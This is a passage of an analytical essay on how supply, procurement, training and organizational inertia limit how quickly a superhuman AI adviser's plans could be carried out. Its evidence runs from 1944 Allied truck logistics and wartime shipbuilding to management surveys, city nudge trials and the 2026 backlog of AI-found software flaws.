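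Mass production is different, because each copy needs materials, machine time and usually labour. An oracle could design a product that is easier to make or a factory that needs fewer workers, but somebody would still have to build the factory. Lockheed's long delay between the first P-80 and the first 45 production aircraft suggests as much.

An occupying force needs people in many places at once. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual cites a common minimum of 20 troops or police for every 1,000 residents, or 200,000 for a country of ten million. That ratio is a rule of thumb, and a brilliant political settlement might make most of the troops unnecessary. But even if superhuman advice reduced the requirement by 90 percent, the occupier would still need 20,000 people.

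Public services have the same problem. In the cholera plan, a technician can visit two water points a day, so an elite team of 50 could test only 500 of the 4,000 in each five-day week. The team would need a plan that requires far fewer visits, or help from the ministry's ordinary staff.

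## Historical records of military supply, procurement and training

Like the technicians in the cholera plan, the trucks that supply an army can make only so many trips a day. Armies keep unusually detailed records of deliveries, purchases and training courses, and these records are some of the best evidence on how long it takes to carry out a plan once somebody has thought of it.

### Trucks, distance and consumption

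The historian Martin van Creveld argued in *Supplying War* (1977) that from the Thirty Years War until the First World War, European armies mostly lived off the country they marched through. According to *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"*, he thought most of them needed a continuous supply line only if they stopped and ate everything nearby. The German armies that invaded France in 1914 and the Soviet Union in 1941 still took most of their food from the countryside, but they could not find enough fuel, spare parts or shells there. Those had to come from behind the front, so supply became harder the further the armies advanced.

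Suppose N trucks each carry L tons to an army d miles away at v miles an hour, and each round trip includes h hours of loading, unloading and rest. The number of tons they deliver per day is

Q = 24 × N × L / (2d/v + h)

If 1,000 trucks carry five tons each at 25 miles an hour, with 12 hours per round trip for loading and rest, they deliver 6,000 tons a day to an army 100 miles away. At 400 miles they deliver about 2,700 tons. Cutting the 12 hours to six would increase deliveries by 43 percent at 100 miles but by only 16 percent at 400 miles, where driving takes up most of the trip. The trucks also burn more fuel on longer trips, and that fuel has to be delivered too.

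In *Logistics in perspective* (2023), van Creveld describes military supply as an endless series of difficulties and wonders how armies managed to move at all. A superhuman planner could foresee many of these difficulties. The Allied campaign in France in 1944 gives some idea of how much that foresight might have helped.

### The supply crisis of autumn 1944

*The Tyranny of Logistics*, a chapter in Roland Ruppenthal's official history of US Army supply in Europe, compares the Allies' plans with what happened after they landed in Normandy. Planners had expected to support no more than 12 American divisions at the river Seine 90 days after the landings. On day 90, 4 September, the army's supply organization was supporting 16 divisions 150 miles beyond the Seine. Ten days later, American troops were near Aachen on the German border, about 230 days ahead of schedule and at the end of supply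 lines 450 miles long.

Ruppenthal gives the tonnages in another chapter, *Forward Movements*. In mid-September the troops at the front needed more than 13,000 tons a day, and the supply organization delivered about 11,000. They also needed at least 150,000 tons to replace equipment, build up reserves and provide winter clothing. A division and its share of supporting troops needed 650 tons a day to fight effectively. It received 550, and the armies had to fetch 150 of those in their own trucks. Most supplies were plentiful in Normandy, but the army lacked enough transport to move them.

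Commanders got more trucks by taking them from newly arrived divisions, which then could not move. The army had also set up the Red Ball Express, a truck service that ran day and night on special routes. HistoryNet reports that the service carried 12,342 tons on 29 August, its fifth day, and never matched that again. Ruppenthal's chapter *Transportation Developments* puts its average over 81 days at 5,088 tons a day.

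The same chapter has enough detail to estimate what better planning could have added. In the last week of September, the service had about 5,400 trucks. The average truck carried 5.3 tons on a round trip of 714 miles, which took 71.2 hours. If every truck had started a new trip as soon as it finished the last one, the service would have sent out about 9,600 tons a day. It sent out 8,209, or 85 percent of that.

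The trips offered more room for improvement. Driving 714 miles at 25 miles an hour takes less than 29 hours, so the trucks probably spent more than half of each trip loading, unloading, waiting or standing by the road. If the army had halved the time not spent driving, the average trip would have taken 50 hours and the same trucks could have carried about 3,500 more tons a day, which is more than the front's shortfall in mid-September. Covering the reserves and replacement equipment would still have taken weeks, and the depots would have needed more people to load the extra truckloads.

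The army later found some of these savings by itself. The ABC Haul, which began carrying supplies from the port of Antwerp on 30 November, had about two trailers for every tractor, so drivers could leave one trailer to be loaded and collect another. One commander controlled the whole route. A round trip of about 180 miles took 20 hours, including perhaps 13 non-driving hours, compared with about 43 non-driving hours on the Red Ball. Part of the difference is due to the Red Ball's longer trips, which required more rest.

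A superhuman adviser could have recommended this system in August. The Red Ball's staff had no precedent to follow and improved their procedures by trial and error. They also argued for weeks with the commands along the route about road maintenance and who controlled the cargo, until the army put a higher headquarters in charge on 5 October. Good advice could have saved much of that time. It is less clear that advice could have saved the trucks, which needed 1,500 repairs a day by the end of September. Drivers were tired, and they often overloaded their trucks and drove too fast. Proper maintenance would have kept more trucks working in October, but only by taking some off the road in September, when the armies most wanted them.

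An oracle would also have had trouble finding out how much the trucks were delivering. The supply organization reported delivering 127,000 tons in nine days in September. The armies counted 84,000, including 23,000 they had brought forward themselves. About 40,000 tons came from stocks that the armies had left behind during their advance, which the supply organization had already counted as delivered. The armies also complained that the supply organization sent goods they had not asked for, and suspected it of trying to set tonnage records. Because they never knew what would arrive, they had a reason to exaggerate their requests and hoard supplies. An oracle could have found some of these errors by comparing both sides' records, if both had been willing to share them.

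The most valuable advice might have been about where to fight. British troops captured Antwerp on 4 September 1944 with its docks largely intact, but German forces still held the banks of the Scheldt, the port's route to the sea. The first cargo ships did not arrive until 28 November. If the Allies had cleared the Scheldt earlier, they could have unloaded supplies about 90 miles from the forward depots. Several commanders instead wanted the available transport for a quick advance into Germany. Planners thought they could supply one thrust of ten or twelve divisions perhaps as far as Frankfurt, but only by halting other armies. A thrust to Berlin would have needed the equivalent of 489 truck companies, and the study that found it feasible assumed that Antwerp would be handling 1,500 tons a day by 15 September. A superhuman adviser would surely have questioned that assumption, and might also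 have persuaded the Allies to open the port first, which would have raised their supply capacity using troops they already had.

### The argument over van Creveld's figures

Historians have disputed several of van Creveld's numbers. He wrote that ammunition made up less than 1 percent of an army's supplies as late as 1870, and that the proportions reversed within the first year of the First World War. Lynn (1993), in *Feeding Mars*, called this comparison misleading. Total demand had grown enormously, and armies now also needed supplies such as fuel and construction materials, so a smaller share for food did not mean soldiers ate less.

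Lynn also doubted that earlier armies could live off the land as easily as van Creveld thought, because villages had too few ovens to bake bread for them. He concluded that the armies must have relied on magazines, stores of supplies prepared in advance. A fortieth-anniversary review of *Supplying War* argues that armies brought field ovens and could still have collected the flour locally. The reviewer thinks van Creveld overstated local supply and Lynn understated how hard it was to move flour over long distances.

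The review also corrects Lynn's claim that fodder made up 90 percent of an army's needs. Lynn assumed that a horse ate 25 kilograms of green fodder a day, but his source used that figure only for the six to eight weeks before the harvest. Afterwards, horses ate about 10 kilograms of dry fodder, which reduces fodder's share to 78 percent. In the reviewer's example, an army collects 400 tons of fodder from five miles away and brings 112.5 tons of food from a magazine 50 miles away. The fodder requires 2,000 ton-miles of transport and the food 5,625, so fodder accounts for most of the weight but only about a quarter of the transport. An adviser would therefore save far more transport by finding food nearby than by finding a way to feed the horses less.

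### From requirement to working equipment

Buying new equipment usually takes much longer than moving it. In the United States, a military service first writes a requirement stating what it needs. The Defense Department then includes the programme in a budget that it starts preparing about two years before the money becomes available, and Congress must approve the spending. Officials invite bids and sign a contract. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has up to 100 days to decide, and work normally stops in the meantime. The contractor then develops the equipment, and military crews test it under realistic conditions. Finally, the first units receive it and learn to operate and maintain it, a stage known as initial operational capability.

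GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time from the start of a major programme to that last stage at just over 12 years. This figure seems to be largely a forecast. The 43 programmes that had reached the stage took 132 months (11 years) on average, while the 17 that had a date for it but had not yet reached it were expected to take 149 months. GAO expects the average to rise further. Eight programmes had delayed tests or production decisions without changing their final dates much, and another six were still working out new dates.

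Some of this time goes on technology that does not work yet. The department has a faster route for programmes that should finish within five years, but 18 of the 40 that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, went into full-rate production within five years. An oracle could help a lot by solving engineering problems or by pointing out which technologies were not ready. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle entered the faster route seven years before its managers identified its critical technologies, which an oracle with access to the designs could probably have identified in an afternoon.

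Officials might still have reasons to ignore such advice. According to Legis1's summary, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) found that the services have to secure long-term funding before they fully understand what they need. This encourages them to award large contracts and commit the money quickly, before it goes to another programme. An official in that position has little to gain from advice to wait two years until the technology works.

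Continuing a failing program can be very expensive. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. The Navy cut a planned class of 20 frigates to two after years of design changes. Better advice at the start might have prevented either failure or led to an earlier cancellation, which would have freed money and engineers for other work.

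In November 2025 the department announced a reform meant to speed up delivery. It plans to manage related programmes together, fit testing to the size of each programme and explore a new way to deliver combinations of commercial products within 24 months of a request. By July 2026 it was still introducing these changes, and GAO's assessment shows no improvement in average delivery times. Eight months is too short to judge the reform's effect on programmes that take a decade. But GAO found that the department had struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same aim. Most programmes also reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most were not replacing staff who had left.

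### American production in the Second World War

American industry expanded much faster during the Second World War, although it still needed years. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year, when the country was building only a few thousand. Factories produced almost that many in 1942 and about 96,000 in 1944. The government had more power over industry than in peacetime. In early 1942, for example, it stopped civilian car production, which freed factories and workers for military orders.

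Shipyards also built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, which were cargo vessels with a standard design. The first took 244 days from the laying of its keel to delivery. By 1943 the average was around six weeks. These ships became a standard example of the learning curve, in which the labour needed for each unit falls by a fixed percentage every time total output doubles. The labour needed for the nth ship is

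Cₙ = C₁ × n⁻ᵇ

where b measures how quickly the yard learns. If each doubling cuts labour by 20 percent, b is 0.32, and the hundredth ship needs only 23 percent as much labour as the first.

Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used wartime records to show that practice explained only part of this improvement. If it had explained all of it, advice could not easily have replaced practice, because each yard would have had to build many ships before it became fast. Yards had also invested in new equipment, and the estimated rate of learning changed when Thompson accounted for this. Some Liberty ships cracked and a few broke in two, and his data on quality suggest that some of the increase in productivity came from building worse ships.

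An oracle could have warned the Liberty shipyards about cracks and given them some of the knowledge they gained through practice, such as a better order for assembling the parts. The yards would still have needed cranes, steel and tens of thousands of welders. They might have retained the knowledge, since Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found that yards forgot much less than earlier studies had reported, and perhaps nothing.

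Comparing a six-week ship with a 12-year weapons programme exaggerates how much slower government has become. The six weeks cover building another copy of a finished design in an existing yard, while the 12 years include developing and testing the technology. The wartime record is better evidence of how fast an organization can expand production than of how fast it can create something new.

### Short cycles in Ukraine

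Ukraine has bought and improved drones much faster than the American system usually allows. Soldiers and manufacturers there have often described changing a product within weeks of a new Russian countermeasure. Military units deal directly with the firms, so a complaint from the front can reach an engineer the same day. Under a government scheme, units also earn points for confirmed strikes and spend them on equipment in an online marketplace. The people who use the equipment therefore choose it, and they quickly learn in combat whether they chose well.

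This works partly because drones are cheap and many small firms make them. If a version fails, the army can switch to another without losing years of work, which a submarine programme cannot do. The reports also come largely from people with a reason to promote the system, and a firm that changes its product in two weeks may need much longer to supply the whole army. Still, an oracle would probably be most useful in an organization like this, because it could see the results of its advice within days and correct its mistakes.

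### Training people to use what is new

Training people to use the equipment also takes time. As war approached, the US Army's air arm shortened its basic flying training from a year to about seven months. It trained more than 190,000 pilots between mid-1939 and August 1945, but most needed several more months of training in combat aircraft before they could fight. Shortening courses too much was dangerous. By the last year of the war, new German fighter pilots had less than half as many flying hours as the Allied pilots they met, and they suffered very heavy losses.

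The number of instructors limits how quickly training can expand. Suppose an air force has 100 instructors, each of whom can teach five students in a seven-month course. If all the graduates become instructors, there are 600 instructors after one course and 3,600 after two, and the third course produces 18,000 pilots. But the air force gets no combat pilots until that course ends, after 21 months. If an oracle taught the theory and helped each instructor handle ten students, the second course would produce 11,000 pilots after 14 months. The air force would need enough aircraft and fuel for all of them.

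A planner can also look for instructors outside the military. In 1939 the Army contracted nine civilian flying schools to give its recruits their first lessons, so it did not have to build all the schools and train all the instructors itself. An oracle could search for more such arrangements, but they would be harder to find for modern fighters, which no civilian school flies. The US Air Force now spends about a year on basic pilot training, followed by months on a particular aircraft. In the early 2020s it aimed for about 1,500 new pilots a year but trained about 1,300, partly because it was short of instructors and working training aircraft.

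Some armed forces adopt new methods much more easily than others. The political scientist Michael Horowitz explained this with his adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that adopting an innovation takes money and "organizational capital", the ability to change how a force recruits, trains and fights. He expected organizations to have more organizational capital if they were young, spent more on experiments and did not define their main task too narrowly.

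Britain had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan had overtaken it in carrier warfare by the Second World War. This was partly because of money and partly because the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the years between the wars, which limited the navy's influence over their design and crews.

The theory suggests that an oracle's owner could be rich and still gain little. Buying access to an oracle might be cheap, but using it well could mean closing a planning staff or promoting different officers. A new force with few settled habits might find that easier than an old one. Organizational capital is hard to measure in advance, however, which is a problem for the theory. If researchers judge an armed force to be flexible because it adopted an innovation, they cannot use its flexibility to explain the adoption.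 Horowitz's indicators, such as an organization's age, reduce this problem, but age is a very rough guide to how an organization will react to an oracle.

### Plans drafted by AI

The US Air Force has been testing how much time AI can save in military planning. In its experiments, battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, solve simulated problems with and without AI tools. In the first experiment, in spring 2025, they worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with software that suggested possible actions. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that decisions took a seventh as long with the software, which made about as many errors as people did. Practice may explain part of the time saved, because the scenario with the software came second.

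In the second experiment, people produced three attack plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). A general said that not all of the AI plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, so it took an expert to find them. In Air University's more favourable account, the software was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Nobody could check that many by hand, so human checking time can become the main limit.

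The results were better in the third experiment, in September 2025. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, of which 48 percent were viable. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the AI tools were up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) gives reasons for caution. The organizers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The company behind the best tool had also spent time cleaning up the data and rewriting the briefing documents so that its software could use them. But the companies had little time to build these tools, and AI has improved a great deal since.

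Drafting these plans is one of 13 steps the Air Force lists for producing a plan that forces can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, the process would take just over four hours, and cutting one step to two minutes would save about 7 percent. AI may speed up other steps too, and in May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for three of them. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one captain said a team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 to 60 minutes that one used to take. That is one person's impression, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that analysts were still working through the data.

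People still made the final decision in all these experiments, and their authority was still limited. An Air Force battle manager cannot order a space or cyber operation, however good the plan, and has to pass the options to a commander who can. Getting this additional clearance could easily take longer than drafting the plan.

The forces also have to get the software onto the networks they would use in a war. The experiments took place on unclassified systems, partly because it can take months to certify new software for classified ones. After another experiment in July 2026, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* described the Air Force as still preparing to move the software onto wartime networks.

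## Surveys and follow-up studies of whether proven advice is used

The Air Force's planning tools have not reached wartime networks, which is unsurprising because the tools are new. But some organizations also neglect good advice that is old, public and almost free. Engineers have known for decades that a factory should record why its machines break down, yet many factories still don't. An oracle's owner therefore cannot assume that organizations will use better advice.

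### How the World Management Survey scores firms

The World Management Survey is the best-known attempt to measure how many firms use such practices. The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen started it in 2004 with the consulting firm McKinsey. An interviewer telephones a factory manager and asks about 18 practices for monitoring performance, setting targets and managing people. According to PEDL, a research programme on private firms in poorer countries, the interviewer scores each practice from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The firm's score is the average.

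Almost any manager would say yes if asked whether the factory tracks its performance. Interviewers therefore ask open questions, such as what the factory tracks, how often, and who sees the figures. A factory that checks a few numbers now and then scores 1, and one that measures continuously and shows the results to all its staff scores 5. Managers do not know they are being scored, and interviewers do not know the firm's financial results. According to the World Management Survey's *WMS Methodology*, interviewers also present the call as a confidential conversation and begin with uncontroversial questions.

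The first large study, Bloom and Van Reenen's *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), covered 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Firms with higher management scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. When researchers interviewed a second manager at 64 of the firms, the two scores correlated at about 0.73, so a firm's score did not depend too much on which manager took the call.

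By 2016 the survey covered more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries. Manufacturers score an average of about 3.3 in the United States and about 2.7 in India, China and Brazil, but scores vary much more within each country, with some firms below 2 and others above 4. Hospitals, schools and shops also vary a great deal. In a separate survey of more than 30,000 American factories, about 40 percent of the variation in management was between factories in the same firm. A practice that works in one factory may therefore not spread even to another in the same firm.

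Within a narrowly defined American industry, a factory near the top typically produces almost twice as much as one near the bottom from the same labour, machines and materials. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates that management practices account for about 30 percent of such differences. An earlier review, *The New Empirical Economics of Management* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2014), put the share at about a quarter, and PEDL (2017) puts it at about a third for the United States and the United Kingdom. If 30 percent is right and the practices cause the difference, a factory near the bottom could raise its output by a little over 20 percent by copying the practices of one near the top, though the better factory would still produce about 60 percent more.

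The practices may not be the cause, though. A profitable firm can spare time for targets and charts, and a good manager may improve a firm in ways the interviewers don't ask about. McKinsey designed the scoring grid as a quick guide to how well a client was managed. Some researchers also doubt that any practice is best for every firm. A randomized trial in Indian textile firms gives stronger evidence that these practices raise productivity.

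### Why good practices stay unused

Many managers do not know that their firm has a problem. At the end of the interview, managers rate their own firm's management from 1 to 10. The average rating is about 7, and the ratings are almost uncorrelated with the firm's performance. An oracle with access to a factory's records could correct the manager's impression in minutes, but a manager who thinks the factory is already well run may never ask.

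Bloom and Van Reenen found that bad management was more common where competition was weak and where a family had handed control of the firm to the eldest son. They calculated that these two factors accounted for about half of the long tail of badly managed firms. A firm with few competitors can waste money and survive. A family that always picks the eldest son considers only one candidate, who may make less effort if he knows the job will be his. If an oracle recommended hiring someone else, the family would still have to agree.

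Competition may also raise average scores mainly by driving badly run firms out of business. That would take years, and it would improve an industry without any manager taking advice. Ministries don't face this pressure, because governments don't close a health department when another country's is better. Consistent with this, government-owned firms tend to score poorly.

Missing skills are another obstacle. Firms with better-educated managers and workers score higher, perhaps because reading a chart of defects and deciding how to respond takes some training. An oracle could reduce this obstacle more easily than the others, by explaining the chart to the machine operator. Foreign-owned multinationals score well in almost every country, although they hire most of their staff locally. This suggests that many ordinary workers could follow better practices if the owner knew about them and insisted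 on them, although multinationals may pick the best local workers.

### Hybrid corn and the speed of adoption

A survey taken at one date cannot show whether a practice will eventually spread. Hybrid corn has a much longer record, which the economist Zvi Griliches analysed in 1957. Breeders produced the new seed by crossing inbred lines, and it yielded perhaps 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary seed. Griliches found that the share P of a state's corn land planted with hybrids followed an S-shaped curve:

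P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is the time in years, K is the share at which adoption levels off, a determines when adoption starts, and b determines how fast it spreads. Going from 10 to 90 percent of K takes about 4.4/b years. In Iowa b was about 1, so this took a little over four years. In Alabama b was about 0.5, so it took nearly nine years, and adoption started roughly a decade later.

Griliches thought profit explained most of these differences. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and they began in the Corn Belt, where they could sell the most seed. Farmers then switched faster where the extra yield was worth more per acre. Alabama's farmers were late partly because they had no suitable hybrids to plant. An oracle might have told breeders which lines to cross, but they would still have needed several growing seasons to test the new hybrids and multiply the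 seed.

Even in Iowa, farmers were cautious about the seed. Sociologists interviewed farmers in two communities there and found that most had heard of it years before they relied on it, and that many first tried it on a small part of their land. Their caution was sensible, because a farmer who planted all their land with a bad variety could lose a year's income.

Never adopting can be sensible too. Tavneet Suri's 2011 study of hybrid maize in Kenya found that farmers differed greatly in how much they would gain. Some of those who did not use hybrids would have gained very little, while others could have had much larger harvests but lived far from anyone who sold seed and fertilizer. A researcher who knew only the average increase in yield might conclude that both groups were making a mistake and recommend advice, when the second group needed a nearby supplier.

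### What official surveys of AI use measure

Firms' use of AI is at an earlier point on such a curve. According to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, 20 percent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. The share was about 17 percent among small firms and 55 percent among large ones. If the overall share follows Griliches's curve and every firm eventually adopts AI, b is about 0.47, close to Alabama's figure for corn. Adoption would then take seven or eight years to rise from 20 to 90 percent. But two years of data are a weak basis for a forecast, and AI has improved a lot since then.

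The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In autumn 2025 the US Census Bureau found that between 9 and 10 percent of American firms had recently used AI to produce goods or services. When it changed the question to cover any business function, the share rose to about 17 percent. Both surveys count a firm as a user if one department drafts emails with a chatbot, which is very different from reorganizing a factory on an AI system's advice.

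Most American firms that did not plan to use AI told the Census Bureau that it did not apply to their business. The data don't distinguish firms that may be right about that, such as a small roofing company, from firms that are probably wrong, such as an accounting firm. In the EU, firms that had considered AI and decided against it most often cited a lack of expertise.

Some firms may be waiting for something better. Suppose a tool costs $50,000 to install and saves $20,000 a year, but next year's version will cost $20,000 and save $40,000 a year. A firm that waits a year gives up $20,000 in savings but avoids spending $50,000 on the current version. The faster AI improves, the more often waiting will be the right decision, so slow adoption does not always mean an organization is slow.

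### Seventy-three trials in American cities

An organization has less excuse for not using advice that it has tested itself and found to work. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) checked how often American cities fail to use such advice. Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services, helped cities run randomized trials of "nudges". These were small changes to letters, emails and text messages, such as plainer wording in a letter about an unpaid traffic fine. From March 2021, the researchers spent a year asking 67 departments in 30 cities what had happened after 73 of these trials.

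Conditions were nearly ideal for adoption. The changes were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and lawyers and communications teams had approved them before each trial. The nudges also worked, raising the share of people who did what the city wanted by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15 percent. Yet the cities later used a tested nudge in only 20 of the 73 cases, or 27 percent. Two other studies that tracked many innovations found rates of 24 percent for development projects with American aid funding and 54 percent for regional policy experiments in China.

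Strong evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a nudge. They adopted 30 percent of the nudges that had a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25 percent of those that had no effect or a negative one. They adopted 38 percent in the third of trials with the largest effects and 17 percent in the third with the smallest, but with so few trials this gap could be due to chance. Larger cities adopted a slightly larger share than smaller ones. Cities adopted 33 percent of nudges when a staff member who had worked on the trial was still in the department and 19 percent when none was, but this gap could also be due to chance.

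The best predictor of adoption by far was whether the city had been sending the message before the trial. Cities adopted 67 percent of the changes to existing communications and 12 percent of the new ones. Before the results were public, 118 researchers, officials and others predicted, on average, a gap of 11 percentage points. The actual gap was 55. The percentages DellaVigna and colleagues report imply the following counts.

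| Result of the trial | Adopted, existing communication | Adopted, new communication |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and statistically significant | 9 of 10 | 1 of 23 |
| Anything else | 5 of 11 | 5 of 29 |
| All trials | 14 of 21 | 6 of 52 |

Cities therefore seem to have used evidence quite well when they already had a letter to change, but they dropped 22 of the 23 new messages that had clearly worked. Two of the dropped messages had effects of more than 20 percentage points.

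The cost of paper and postage does not explain the gap, which was just as large for online messages that cost almost nothing to send. Differences in how well cities were run do not explain it either, since the same gap appeared between trials within the same city. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it to inertia. A department that sends a letter every year already has staff and a schedule for it, so it only has to change the text. After a trial of a new letter, somebody has to arrange for the city to send it again. Whenever a city did not adopt a new message, it sent nothing at all, so disagreement over wording was not the reason.

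Nobody assigned the existing and new messages at random, and they differed in other ways. Existing messages were more often physical letters and more often about collecting money. But when the researchers adjusted for these and many other differences, the gap grew slightly, to 60 points. Among the American-funded development projects, those that used existing distribution networks were also three times as likely to spread widely, although they may have been cheaper too.

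The researchers then asked city officials what would help them adopt a successful nudge. The officials' first choice was for decision-makers to make it a priority, ahead of money, training and extra staff. Stronger evidence and reminders came last. A mayor who owned an oracle could easily make one new letter a priority, but not a thousand. The mayor might get more from asking the oracle to improve the letters, forms and inspections the city already has.

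DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the nudges the cities adopted improved results by an average of 0.89 percentage points per trial, compared with 2.70 if they had adopted every nudge with a positive effect. The second figure is probably too high, because it uses the best-performing version from each trial, which sometimes did best by chance, and assumes that the effect would last. It also leaves out the staff time needed to send a new letter, so some cities may have been right not to adopt a nudge. The 27 percent adoption rate also understates what some cities learned. After 22 percent of the trials, officials reported using a similar nudge elsewhere or running trials of their own.

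### Software repair in 2026

Most of those nudges could wait a year without much harm, but delay in fixing a software security flaw can give attackers time to find it too. In 2026 AI systems began finding enormous numbers of these flaws, and people had to decide which were real, fix them and install the fixes. This is probably the closest thing so far to a large test of how ordinary organizations handle superhuman advice, although the AI also helps write the fixes.

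Some organizations have become much faster at fixing security flaws. Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026. That was more than in all of 2020, its previous record year, and brought the total for 2026 past 4,000. Microsoft credits language models with finding so many. Anthropic reported in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained more than five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

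The results differ for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to look for flaws in important software. By 2 November the project had found 37,966 possible flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws reported to them.

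That is too pessimistic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that Anthropic's dashboard, which includes repairs by maintainers who never answered the report, counts 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as repaired, or 12 percent. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain some of its harsh tone. Many of the reports were probably also recent, since more than 4,600 of the ledger's 7,349 entries appeared after 8 September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Still, the list of possible flaws grew by 11,813 in those eight weeks, and the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

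Most of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer, because people check them first. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of the 29,000, and that human capacity was the bottleneck. It began sending unchecked reports to projects that asked for them, which moves the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, went through 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Nine were still undecided.

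Checking flaws before reporting them seems to help. In KIberblick's own, much smaller search, someone verifies every flaw and attaches evidence to the report. The search found 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. Those projects may have been easier to deal with, but a maintainer with one evening a week can do more with five reliable reports than with fifty doubtful ones. An adviser that was nearly always right and could prove it would remove much of this backlog.

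AI can also speed up the repairs, which is one reason Anthropic is shortening the time it gives maintainers before it publishes a flaw. The limit has long been 90 days. From January 2027 it will be 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

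As long as some of the repairs are wrong, a skilled engineer has to check them too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models to repair six complex flaws, and the models seldom succeeded completely. Their repairs often left some ways to attack open or changed how the program behaved. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, and newer models are better.

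Thousands of other organizations then have to install the repair. Many test each update first in case it breaks something, and Krebs reports that the huge monthly batches are straining the teams that do this. In November 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several US agencies. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes experts who think hurried updates caused some of them. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, also describe how rushing to repair flaws can cause new faults. However, the US government found no sign that the outages were connected. If hurried updates do cause outages, an organization that tests for an extra week may lose less than one that installs every update immediately.

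An organization may not need to install every fix quickly. By mid-October, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws that year, while the US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of those attackers are known to have used. An expert quoted by Krebs advises security teams to start with those 26. Leaving a large backlog of minor flaws can therefore be reasonable. This is risky because nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use next, and Anthropic warns that a flaw one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. An oracle could be very useful if it could pick out the few dozen fixes that matter most.

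Authority over the software also makes a large difference. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That is nearly 30 times the number of repairs it has counted in open-source projects. The two totals may cover very different kinds of problem. But Anthropic can assign its own engineers to a repair and tell them when to install it, whereas it can only send reports to the 680 open-source projects it has contacted and wait for them to act.

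## Field experiments that gave firms better advice

The World Management Survey cannot show whether better advice would improve a badly run firm. Researchers have tested this in randomized trials with large weaving companies in India, very small businesses in Kenya and technology startups in many countries. The results range from nearly doubled revenue to no clear effect.

### Consultants in Indian weaving plants

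In *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2018), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues describe a trial they began in 2008 with 17 family-owned firms near Mumbai, which wove cotton cloth in 28 plants. The average firm had about 270 employees and sold $7.5 million of cloth a year, which made it large by Indian standards.

The researchers hired an international consulting firm to introduce 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as servicing machines before they break down. The plants already collected much of the information they needed. Before the trial, 93 percent of the treatment plants recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29 percent checked these records daily, and none had a standard way of acting on them.

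In both groups, the consultants spent a month examining each plant and then gave its managers a detailed analysis with recommendations. In the treatment group, a consultant worked with the managers for four more months, adjusting the new procedures until employees could carry them out without trouble. The trial therefore compares advice alone with advice plus practical help.

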